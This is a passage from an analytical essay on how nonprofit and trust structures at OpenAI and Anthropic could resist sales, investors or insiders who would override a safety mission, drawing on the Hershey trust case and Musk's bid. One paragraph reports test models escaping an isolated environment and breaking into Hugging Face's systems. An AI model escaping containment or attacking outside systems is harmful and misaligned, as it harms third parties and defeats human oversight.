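Bids arrived ten days later. Wrigley offered $12.5 billion in cash and shares and promised to keep the local factories open, while Nestlé and Cadbury together offered $10.5 billion. On 17 September the trustees voted 10–7 to reject every bid. The next day, the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania upheld the judge's order on appeal in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (2002). The court held only that the judge had reasonable grounds for the order, and did not decide whether Fisher could block a lawful sale. One judge dissented, arguing that the law did not make the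 attorney general a co-trustee.

In November Pennsylvania changed its law to require trustees in this position to notify the attorney general and the company's workers before selling control. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the sale is necessary, for example to avoid harming the charity's purpose.

Klick and Sitkoff think Fisher served his campaign at the children's expense. From changes in Hershey's share price, they estimate that cancelling the sale cost the trust about $850 million and all shareholders together about $2.7 billion. These estimates are based on a few weeks of one company's share prices and depend on investors having judged the bids correctly. Still, the trustees could probably have sold for far more than the $65 at which the shares traded after they cancelled the sale.

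Nobody made Hershey's trustees take the best price, and the officials involved all pushed them not to. A lab's nonprofit would have an even better reason to refuse, because its directors would be protecting safety, which is close to the centre of the nonprofit's purpose. Hershey's trustees gave up money for the sake of a town that was not part of the trust's stated purpose.

If an attorney general can block a sale to save local jobs, as in Hershey, another might press a nonprofit to accept a less careful buyer who promises to build data centres in the state. That official could cite the Hershey court's reasoning, though the appeal court never endorsed it and courts in other states need not follow it.

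### Musk's offer for OpenAI

In early 2025 OpenAI was planning to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run and control the business. Fortune (2025) reported that the nonprofit would keep a stake and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

On 10 February, a group including Musk, his AI company xAI and several investment firms offered to buy the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. In the letter of intent described in *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline* (Mathews, 2025), the group proposed to pay $97.375 billion in cash, without depending on outside lenders. But the final price was open to negotiation, and the buyers first wanted access to OpenAI's records, facilities and staff. OpenAI had until 10 May to agree to a sale or decline in writing.

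Two days later Musk said in a court filing that he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI stopped its conversion. On 14 February the nonprofit's board unanimously rejected the offer. The board's chairman, Bret Taylor, said, "OpenAI is not for sale" (Fortune, 2025). In its letter, the board called the bid "not in the best interests" of OpenAI's mission (TheWrap, *OpenAI Rejects Elon Musk's $97.4 Billion Bid to Buy the Company*) and said Musk's new conditions showed the proposal was "not a bid at all" (CBS News). Another of OpenAI's lawyers said in a statement that it was not up to a competitor to decide what served the mission (Thurrott, *OpenAI Formally Rejects Buyout Offer*).

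The board had good legal grounds to refuse the bid. The directors' duty was to the mission, and the Revlon duty to get the best price did not apply because it protects shareholders, which the nonprofit did not have. The buyers also included a direct competitor. Musk had said he wanted to make OpenAI focused on safety again, but Mathews mentions no binding safety terms in the letter.

The claim that OpenAI was not for sale is easier to question, because OpenAI's business was itself trying to acquire the nonprofit's assets. In the hospital case, the attorney general's office had told the board that once it decided to sell, it had to consider all responsible proposals and treat bidders equally. Rose Chan Loui, who runs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, similarly told Fortune (2025) that a company that says it is considering a sale must at least consider outside offers.

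The board could consider Musk's offer and still reject it. Chan Loui says in 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod* that the directors had to ask whether the offer would serve the mission better than OpenAI's own plan, under which the nonprofit would give up control. A third option, in which the nonprofit keeps control and doesn't sell to anyone, fits the hospital ruling best.

### Did the bid set a minimum price?

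Chan Loui argued that the offer "sets a floor" on what the nonprofit should receive. Fortune reported that the offer was much higher than what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had planned to pay. If the directors had accepted shares worth $40 billion from OpenAI's investors for the same assets, they would have had to explain to an attorney general why they were giving up another $57 billion.

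OpenAI's directors might have been able to justify accepting less than Musk's bid. His price was not final, and a competitor might bid high simply to disrupt OpenAI's plans. Shares in a growing company could also turn out to be worth more than cash. So the bid was strong evidence of value, but it did not set a strict legal minimum.

The nonprofit's assets may also have been worth more than Musk offered. Buyers typically pay 20–30% extra for control of a company, and sometimes as much as 70%, according to Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*. OpenAI was reportedly discussing an investment that would value it at up to $300 billion. At that valuation, a premium of 20–30% would make control alone worth $60–90 billion. If the nonprofit's rights to future profits were worth a quarter of the company, they would add $75 billion, bringing the total to at least $135 billion.

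Even this calculation leaves out the nonprofit's power to hold back a dangerous model at the expense of profit, since investors pay extra for control in order to make more money. Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, told Obsolete that if artificial general intelligence arrived within five years, control could be worth "almost infinite amounts of money", or everyone could be dead. An appraiser can try to estimate the profits, but there is no market price for the power to prevent a disaster.

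This argument supports the board's refusal, but it also counts against OpenAI's own plan at the time. If no amount of cash from Musk could replace the nonprofit's control over safety, it is hard to see why a minority stake and a budget for charity could. OpenAI later dropped its proposal to end the nonprofit's control, and the nonprofit kept control in the October 2025 restructuring.

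## What did OpenAI's restructuring decide about safety and profit?

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 removed the cap on its investors' profits but barred the directors of its business from considering those profits in decisions about safety and security. This is stricter than the rule for other Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), whose directors may trade safety off against money. However, the rule depends heavily on a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and almost all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business.

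### From a charity to a company with capped profits

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others set up OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit to pursue AI research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its directors chose their own successors, and it had no shareholders who could object if the directors gave up a profitable project because it looked dangerous.

Donations could not pay for the research OpenAI had planned. In 2019 the board moved OpenAI's staff and operations into a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI capped investors' returns at a multiple of what they put in, which was 100 times for the first investors. The nonprofit would get any profit above the caps.

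The subsidiary was a limited liability company (LLC), a form that lets its founders change or remove managers' fiduciary duties by agreement. OpenAI used this freedom to put its mission ahead of investors' returns. Fried and Reiter report that OpenAI warned investors that the mission took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", and they conclude that no fiduciary duty stopped the nonprofit's directors from harming investors. A corporation can't remove its directors' duty of loyalty by agreement, so OpenAI needed another way to protect the mission when its business became a corporation.

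### What investors wanted in return for their money

Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for it back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. SoftBank then made new funding depend on OpenAI replacing the LLC with a corporation that had no profit cap. Under terms it announced in April 2025, a $40 billion funding round could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

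These conditions put pressure on OpenAI's board but did not give it a new legal duty. The directors could have kept the cap and lost the money. They may have thought OpenAI needed the money to stay among the leading labs and influence how AI developed, but that reason concerns how to pursue the mission, not what they owed investors.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed removing the cap and ending the nonprofit's control of the business. *An Open Letter*, from the campaign Not For Private Gain, argued that giving up control would breach the nonprofit directors' special duty to the public. The campaign's organisers include a former OpenAI employee.

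OpenAI dropped this part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. It still defended its record in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which told California's attorney general that a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations contained "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus.

The Not For Private Gain campaign then pointed out that the LLC's operating agreement put the mission first, but under the revised plan, the PBC's directors would have to do so only if OpenAI wrote that duty into the new company's certificate of incorporation. The attorneys general later required such a clause for safety and security, but not for other decisions.

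Investors therefore got a corporation with no profit cap, but the nonprofit kept control of it. SoftBank's reported condition was about the cap, so OpenAI could meet it without ending the nonprofit's control.

### What the attorneys general required

Delaware and California both had authority over the restructuring, because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, spent a year reviewing it with help from an investment bank, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, set his terms in an agreement with the nonprofit, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). His terms are largely the same as Delaware's.

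The Foundation appoints every director of the PBC through special Class N shares, and one share is enough to keep that power. It can also remove directors. Fried and Reiter explain that other investors can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months if holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation agree. They think this power matters little because the Foundation can immediately choose the replacements. Not For Private Gain is more worried in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), because investors could use the power to remove the directors who care most about the mission.

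On safety and security issues, the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) "must solely consider the Mission" of benefiting humanity, which the PBC shares with the nonprofit. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests. If delaying a model for three months of tests would cost OpenAI $2 billion, its directors could not weigh that loss against the danger of releasing the model, though directors of most PBCs could.

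This rule can also favour release over delay, because the directors could decide that a model's medical uses would help humanity more than further testing would.

An investor might object that section 365(a) of Delaware's corporation statute requires PBC directors to balance three interests, and that a certificate can't override a statute. To avoid this problem, OpenAI's certificate describes the safety rule as the result of having already considered the right balance. No court appears to have tested the clause. Even if the investor were right, the safe harbour in section 365(b) would probably protect informed, disinterested directors who put safety first.

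The Foundation's **Safety and Security Committee** oversees how all of OpenAI develops and releases models. It can demand safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend board meetings and must receive the same information as the directors.

The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or the loss of its power to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Delaware's terms also require advance notice of significant governance changes. But the California agreement does not let the attorney general veto a deal, so an attorney general who objected would probably have to go to court.

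### Where OpenAI wrote the terms down

The rule about safety and profit is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, but the committee's power over the business rests on weaker documents:

| Term | Where it is written | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints every PBC director | PBC's certificate | The PBC's board and stockholders, with the Foundation's written approval |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | PBC's certificate | The PBC's board and stockholders, with the Foundation's written approval |
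| The Foundation must approve a sale of the company or its material assets | PBC's certificate | The PBC's board and stockholders, with the Foundation's written approval |
| The committee must approve the PBC's actions on safety and security | A contract between the Foundation and the PBC | The Foundation and the PBC, which must promptly send California any material change |
| The committee can stop a release | A 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board, and the agreements with the attorneys general | The Foundation's board, after notifying California |
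| OpenAI publishes a yearly report on its mission | The agreements with the attorneys general | OpenAI and the attorneys general together |

OpenAI has not published the contract or the resolution. Nearly the same people control both sides of the contract, so neither side has much reason to enforce it. If they weakened it, the attorneys general would be the main outside check.

The California agreement also has a small gap. It requires 21 days' notice of a change to the PBC's mission, but not of the removal of the rule that directors consider only that mission on safety issues. Removing the rule would contradict another part of the agreement and would probably count as a significant governance change in Delaware, but California might not get the full 21 days to review it.

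### Would the terms survive a sale?

A hostile bidder could not take over OpenAI by buying shares, because the Foundation would still appoint every director even if the bidder bought all the shares the Foundation doesn't own. The Financial Times reported in February 2025, days after Musk's $97.4 billion offer, that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to block a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain warns that if the Foundation's directors are mainly loyal to the business, these rights will protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft without protecting the mission.

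A friendly sale would need the Foundation's written approval. Because the Foundation is a charity, it doesn't have to take the highest price. The PBC's directors don't have to either, if other judges follow the MPower ruling.

OpenAI's certificate might even forbid its directors from choosing the highest price. In the earlier example, the directors of most PBCs could accept either $60 a share with a promise to keep testing or $66 without one. But if the loss of testing is a safety issue, OpenAI's directors can't use the extra $6 to justify it. They would need another reason to accept $66, such as believing that the tests did little good or that the higher bidder would serve the mission better in other ways.

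Of the for-profit companies discussed so far, OpenAI has the rule that comes closest to requiring directors to turn down a higher bid. But OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security". A court might treat the sale as mainly a financial decision and apply the strict rule only to parts of it, such as the terms on testing.

The Foundation's directors could still give some weight to price, since its share of the money would go to the mission. If a higher bid added $600 million to the total price, the Foundation's 26% stake would bring in another $156 million.

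Most of these protections could disappear after a sale. The Foundation's rights last only as long as it holds Class N shares, and the California agreement leaves the decision to give them up to the Foundation's board. A buyer who wanted full control would presumably require the transfer or cancellation of those shares as a condition of the deal. The agreement binds the nonprofit and its subsidiaries but doesn't require a buyer to accept the same terms. The attorneys general would need to negotiate new promises from the buyer, or challenge the sale, before it closed.

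A technology company might also avoid the Foundation's veto over sales by licensing OpenAI's technology and hiring its staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection. The committee could still object if it considered the licence a safety issue.

### Does the Foundation really control the business?

Critics doubt that the Foundation will use its powers. Some wanted the attorneys general to block the restructuring. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, whatever its formal structure. Others thought the final terms were too weak, and CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported criticism that the agreement was full of loopholes.

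The most serious weakness is that the two boards overlap. In September 2026, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). When the Foundation considers removing a PBC director or vetoing a sale, its directors are mostly judging themselves and their own decisions. The attorneys general require yearly training on the separate duties of the two roles, but the PBC's compliance officer helps provide it.

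OpenAI says shared directors help its mission and commercial success advance together and avoid "fragmented governance". Directors who know the business well may be better at spotting its dangers. But Kolter can attend the PBC's meetings and read its papers without joining its board, so OpenAI could give other Foundation directors the same access.

The attorneys general gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. By early September, it had not named one. The two directors it added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

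Critics also worry about the Foundation's financial incentives. It owns 26% of the PBC and will receive more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain argues that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. The rule against considering stockholders' financial interests should limit this problem, but it would be hard to prove that a director had broken it.

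The best evidence that the committee has real power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had resisted its decisions. OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed or why, so outsiders can't tell whether it stopped something dangerous or asked for minor changes.

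Two months later, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. In late June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The committee is overseeing the investigation, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone had told it about the earlier warnings.

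Not For Private Gain cites the attack as a reason to suspect that OpenAI is breaking the rule on safety and profit. That may be true, but the attack doesn't show that any director put money ahead of safety. It is stronger evidence for the campaign's separate complaint that part-time directors can't supervise a company of this size without their own staff. The campaign found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone for this work. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

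Some critics also point to OpenAI's mission statement. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed the statement in its tax filings six times in nine years and finally removed every reference to safety. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor, told Gioino that removing the word "safely" probably wouldn't make much difference, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety. He is right that the certificate and the agreements carry more legal weight than a tax form.

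Fried and Reiter's concern is almost the opposite of the campaign's. They think the Foundation's directors are as legally free to harm investors as the board that dismissed Altman in 2023 was. They don't expect a repeat soon, partly because OpenAI presumably chose the new directors to behave differently, and partly because its engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. So they, too, expect the directors to use much less power than the law gives them.

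Jennings defended the terms as requiring "primacy for safety and security" and said that she and Bonta had an ongoing duty to hold OpenAI to them. She has told the Financial Times that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". Even the campaign accepts that the result was much better than OpenAI's original plan, which would have left the nonprofit with no control for the attorneys general to supervise.

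### What did Musk's lawsuit settle?

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's nonprofit in early 2024, claiming they had broken a founding agreement. He dropped the case in June and filed a similar one in federal court in August. He mainly argued that OpenAI's leaders had turned a charity he helped fund into a business for private gain. In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued.

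A federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026, Gioino reported. Her article doesn't give the jury's reason, so it's unclear from her report how much the verdict settled. If the jury found that Musk had sued too late, it didn't need to decide whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise. A finding that they had never made the promise would have rejected the basis of his case.

Whatever happens on appeal, the verdict concerned Musk's claims about OpenAI's past. The jury was not asked whether the PBC's directors now obey the rule on safety and profit, or whether the Foundation supervises them properly. A jury's verdict also doesn't set a binding precedent for other courts.

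The attorneys general were not parties to the case, so the verdict doesn't stop them from suing. If the Foundation let the PBC release a dangerous model for profit, Jennings or Bonta could argue that its directors had breached their duty to the mission.

### Could a flotation weaken the terms?

OpenAI now expects to go public in 2027. When the restructuring closed, Altman called a listing "the most likely path" because the company needed capital, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. In June 2026 OpenAI filed preliminary IPO papers with the SEC, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). It was then valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

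Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told staff in August that the company would go public in 2027, or sooner if its growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). A month later Altman ruled out 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" to go public (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). He gave safety and alignment work as the reason (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). On 4 November Brockman said he expected OpenAI to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

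OpenAI's board can delay an IPO for safety reasons, and no fiduciary duty requires it to go public by a certain date. But safety may not be the only reason for this delay. Dina also reported that OpenAI's losses were growing and that Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue.

Selling shares to the public would not by itself change the certificate or cancel the committee's contract. The Foundation could retain its Class N shares and keep appointing every director, even if new shares reduced its 26% stake. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contract will remain in place after an IPO.

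The greater risk is that OpenAI changes the terms beforehand to attract investors. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company go back to the attorneys general and ask them to modify the agreement.

OpenAI can't end the California agreement without the attorney general's written consent, but the agreement doesn't require a judge's approval or public input. Voters in Delaware and California elect their attorneys general, so a future one could be more willing to relax the terms than Jennings or Bonta.

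Removing the safety rule from the certificate would also require the Foundation's approval, and its directors would have to justify the removal as good for the mission. They could argue that OpenAI needs money from public investors to keep up with less careful competitors, much as Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. A court might find it hard to reject that argument if the directors sincerely believed it, even though the change would make OpenAI's investors richer.

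## Could a bidder or shareholders override Anthropic's safety mission?

A bidder or Anthropic's public shareholders could not override its safety mission without help from inside the company. Anthropic's seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) chooses most of the directors. Insiders could override the mission more easily, because the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and the founders can approve a sale that the board supports.

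### Five kinds of share

Since its flotation in November 2026, Anthropic has had five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
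| T | The LTBT (one share) | No | Elects and removes most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The founders' control doesn't depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. That implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, so the seven founders together own about 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but neither those gifts nor issuing new stock would reduce the Class F share's 50.1%.

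In its registration statement, Anthropic warned that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote. The one exception is that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside investors, held 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the IPO, according to the final prospectus cited in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). All of those shares are Class N, so neither company can use them to vote for a new board.

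### How Anthropic chooses its directors

The founders choose three of the seven directors through the general vote. The trust elects the other four, but the board's nominating committee must approve the trust's nominee for the seventh seat.

Anthropic has used a Nasdaq exemption to appoint a founder, its president Daniela Amodei, to the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Nasdaq normally expects a listed company's nominating committee to be independent, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

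If the committee kept rejecting the trust's candidates, the trust and the founders would have three directors each. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), explains that the certificate of incorporation in force shortly before the flotation let the chief executive break a tied board vote. If that rule still applies, an empty seat would give Dario Amodei the deciding vote on matters where he has no conflict of interest. This is a realistic possibility because one of the trust's seats became vacant when Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not filled it by early October.

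The trust has seats for five trustees, one of which was empty at the time of the IPO. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and they choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying the nominating committee. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

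### What the trustees can't decide

The trustees choose directors but don't make safety decisions. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic's registration statement expressly denies them authority over strategy or day-to-day management. The trustees don't approve individual models or set the rules for Claude, Anthropic's AI system.

When Bernanke joined, Anthropic described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, but that check is indirect. The trustees advise the board and management, and Anthropic gives them reports on a new model's abilities and safeguards before releasing it. If those reports convinced all the trustees that a model was too dangerous, they could urge the board to delay it and could replace directors who refused, but they could not order the delay themselves. OpenAI's Safety and Security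 Committee can stop a release directly.

Anthropic's directors and managers would make the decision. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust chose Narasimhan, and loops infers that it also chose Liddell.

The trust also doesn't guarantee that a particular safety policy will last. It was already in place in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development.

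### Who can remove the trust?

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and planned to increase the trust's power over the board as time passed and the company raised money. The lawyers who helped design the trust described its original terms in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). A large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, as a safeguard in case the experimental structure went wrong. The required majority would grow over time because the lawyers expected Anthropic to need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

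Before the flotation, changing the certificate's provisions on the trust reportedly required 85% of the voting power, excluding the trust's own shares. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an outside analysis of an earlier certificate, found an alternative route that combined the votes of the founders, at least half of the earliest preferred shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares. The change also required the approval of 75% of the board, according to the same analysis. On a full board of seven, that meant six directors, so any two could have blocked it.

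Those thresholds no longer apply. The later certificate that loops examined let stockholders convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. He concluded that the power to overrule the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which was then private.

The IPO changed who can overrule the trust. The founders and employees can now do so together, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter writer's close reading of the filing. The founders would act through their Class F share and the employees through their Class E stock, which carries votes on certain protections in Anthropic's structure. Employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor.

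Outside investors have therefore lost most of the influence they had under the old rule. They could not reach a majority of the general vote without the founders. Even if the old 85% threshold still applied to the general vote, the founders would have 50.1% of the vote and need another 34.9 percentage points from Class A holders, or about 70% of the Class A votes.

Anthropic has also made more of the rules public. Four days before the registration statement became public, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that Anthropic then filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits.

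Some commercial terms remain blacked out, including the revenue targets attached to some of Google's funding. The trust also doesn't have to publish its advice to the board, so outsiders may never learn whether the trustees objected to a release.

### A hostile tender offer

Suppose a technology company offers $125 for every Anthropic share, about 50% more than the $83 IPO price, and plans to release models faster and with less testing. Anthropic's board opposes the offer, so the company takes it directly to the shareholders, and all of them except the founders agree to sell.

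The bidder would own well over 80% of Anthropic. Amazon's and Google's shares would generally turn into voting Class A shares when sold to an unrelated buyer. But all Class A shares together have only 49.9% of the general vote, however many there are. The founders could keep electing three directors and the trust four, so the bidder would have paid more than $1 trillion without gaining a board seat.

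The founders, like any majority holder in Delaware, may refuse to sell. The trustees have no duty to seek the best price, and under the MPower ruling, the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have no such duty either.

The trust can't stop investors from selling their shares, but it can keep the bidder from choosing most of the board. The directors could also adopt a poison pill to keep the bidder's stake small, citing the danger to the public.

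The bidder's best chance would be a split among the founders. If no majority of them agreed on how to vote, the Class F votes would follow the Class A votes, most of which the bidder would now have. It could then elect three directors and would need to persuade only one of the trust's four directors to get the board's approval for a full merger.

### A friendly merger at a high premium

Now suppose the buyer offers the same $125 a share in a merger, and the founders want to accept. The agreement would need approval from a majority of the board and then a majority of the general vote. The founders hold a majority of that vote on their own, so public shareholders could neither force the merger through nor block it.

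The founders would have a strong financial reason to agree. A premium of $42 a share on 240 million shares is worth about $10 billion to each of them, or $2 billion if they give away 80%. They would be free to vote in their own financial interest. But if the buyer offered them something extra, such as a separate payment for the Class F share, other shareholders could challenge the deal as unfair. The founders could avoid much of that risk by meeting the approval conditions Delaware introduced in 2025.

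The four directors elected by the trust could stop the merger by voting against it. The safe harbour for PBC directors would probably protect them whether they accepted or rejected the premium. They owe their duties to Anthropic and its stockholders, and must use their own judgement instead of taking instructions from the trustees.

The trustees would have to act before the board approved the deal. They could replace directors who supported it, though a new director in the seventh seat would need the nominating committee's approval. Before the flotation, Anthropic's certificate gave the trust advance notice if a majority of the shares was about to change hands. It also required notice before Anthropic transferred a sufficiently capable model, which could matter if a buyer tried to license the technology and hire the staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection.

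The trust can't vote down a merger as a shareholder once the board has approved it, because its Class T share carries no vote on general matters. The Bilanz article reported that the trust could block important decisions, but in a merger that power would come mainly from the trust's influence over the directors.

A merger that eliminated the trust's share could face another obstacle. A merger agreement can normally replace the target's certificate, so the trust's rights are safe only if the special votes that protect them also cover mergers. If they do, the founders would probably need the employees' support as well. If they don't, four willing directors and the founders could end the trust by selling the company. The buyer would then own all of Anthropic and could drop its safety policies.

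Minority shareholders could also try suing the trust. Under Delaware's 2025 definition, a holder with the right to elect most of the board can count as a controlling stockholder, so both the trust and the founders' company might qualify. Shareholders could argue that the trustees knowingly harmed Anthropic by replacing directors to prevent a sale. This would be hard to prove if the trustees believed the buyer was dangerous. No court appears to have considered a controlling stockholder of this kind.

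### A vote to drop PBC status

To make Anthropic an ordinary company, the board would first have to propose an amendment to the certificate. The founders could then provide the necessary majority of the general vote by themselves. Public shareholders could not start the process or stop it.

The trust's four directors could refuse to propose the amendment, but the law would not require them to. A trust that wanted to keep PBC status would therefore need to choose directors who also wanted to keep it. If employees' Class E votes also cover the amendment, the founders would need the employees' consent too.

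Dropping PBC status would not automatically abolish the trust. The trust would still elect four directors, but the Revlon duty would apply to them if they agreed to sell Anthropic for cash.

The trust would matter just as much if Anthropic kept its PBC status. Anthropic created the trust partly because PBC status alone doesn't make directors answerable to the public. If the founders and employees removed the trust, the founders could elect all seven directors through the general vote. Those directors could then recommend dropping PBC status or selling the company, and nobody outside the founders' group could replace them.

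That makes a combined attempt by the founders and employees more dangerous to the mission than any of the three attempts by an outsider. Many employees would have to cooperate, but OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that they could unite against a board. Anthropic's employees now have formal votes and can also resign.

### What happens when the founders leave?

The Class F share disappears if the number of founders in the company that holds it stays below three for 90 days. Selling or giving away Class A shares doesn't count as leaving that company. Once Class F is gone, Class A holders will have all the general votes and elect three directors, and the trust will still elect four.

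According to KSL, Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. A bidder who bought most of the Class A shares would probably have to win several yearly elections to get all three seats. That delay would be similar to the one that helped Airgas.

Even then, the trust's directors could refuse to approve a merger or an amendment. But the bidder would control the shareholder vote and need only one of the trust's four directors to side with its three. The founders could no longer block the deal if the trust chose badly. The bidder's directors might also try to join the nominating committee and keep the seventh seat empty.

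Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave. It would certainly be the most powerful single party, since its share does not expire and the trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic has also planned for someone else obtaining that share. The company's directors would still have to follow its public benefit provisions, even if the new holder had no interest in them.

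### Is the trust too weak, or are the founders too strong?

An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. It also cited a statement by the trust's lawyers that Anthropic and some large, long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust's terms. The public cannot enforce them, although the trust exists partly for its benefit.

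The first part of this criticism is out of date, because the trust can now elect four directors over the objections of every public shareholder. The founders and employees can still overrule the trust, and the nominating committee can keep it from filling the seat that gives it a majority.

Mowshowitz objects instead that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of the four trustees is known mainly for technical work on AI safety. The trustees don't evaluate models themselves, so this may matter less than it seems. But they have to choose directors who can tell when managers are underestimating a danger, and Bernanke's knowledge of central banking won't help much with that choice.

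Popular AI argues that the founders are a greater concern because the structure concentrates authority in a small group. Investors can't vote them out, and customers have even less influence. The registration statement calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but they own billions of dollars in Anthropic stock and run the business that the board is supposed to supervise. The trust is a useful check on them as long as its directors are willing to disagree with the people they work with.

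Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the trust, as Fortune reported in June 2026. If the trustees filled the board with directors who destroyed the company for no good reason, investors could stop them. Trustees who know this may also be more careful.

This argument was stronger before Anthropic went public. Public shareholders now bear most of the losses if the trust makes a mistake, but the founders and employees decide whether to overrule it. The founders own about a tenth of the company and plan to give most of that away, so they might tolerate losses that other investors would not. That helps the mission if the losses pay for safety, but everyone is worse off if the trustees are wrong. Employees may be less willing to accept losses, like ordinary investors, if much of their wealth is in Anthropic shares.

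Anthropic's lawyers called the trust "a kind of modest experiment" in 2023, and Anthropic says in its filing that it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Some flexibility is reasonable, since nobody knows which safeguards AI will need in twenty years. But the people who have that flexibility can use it to remove a good trustee as well as to correct a bad one.

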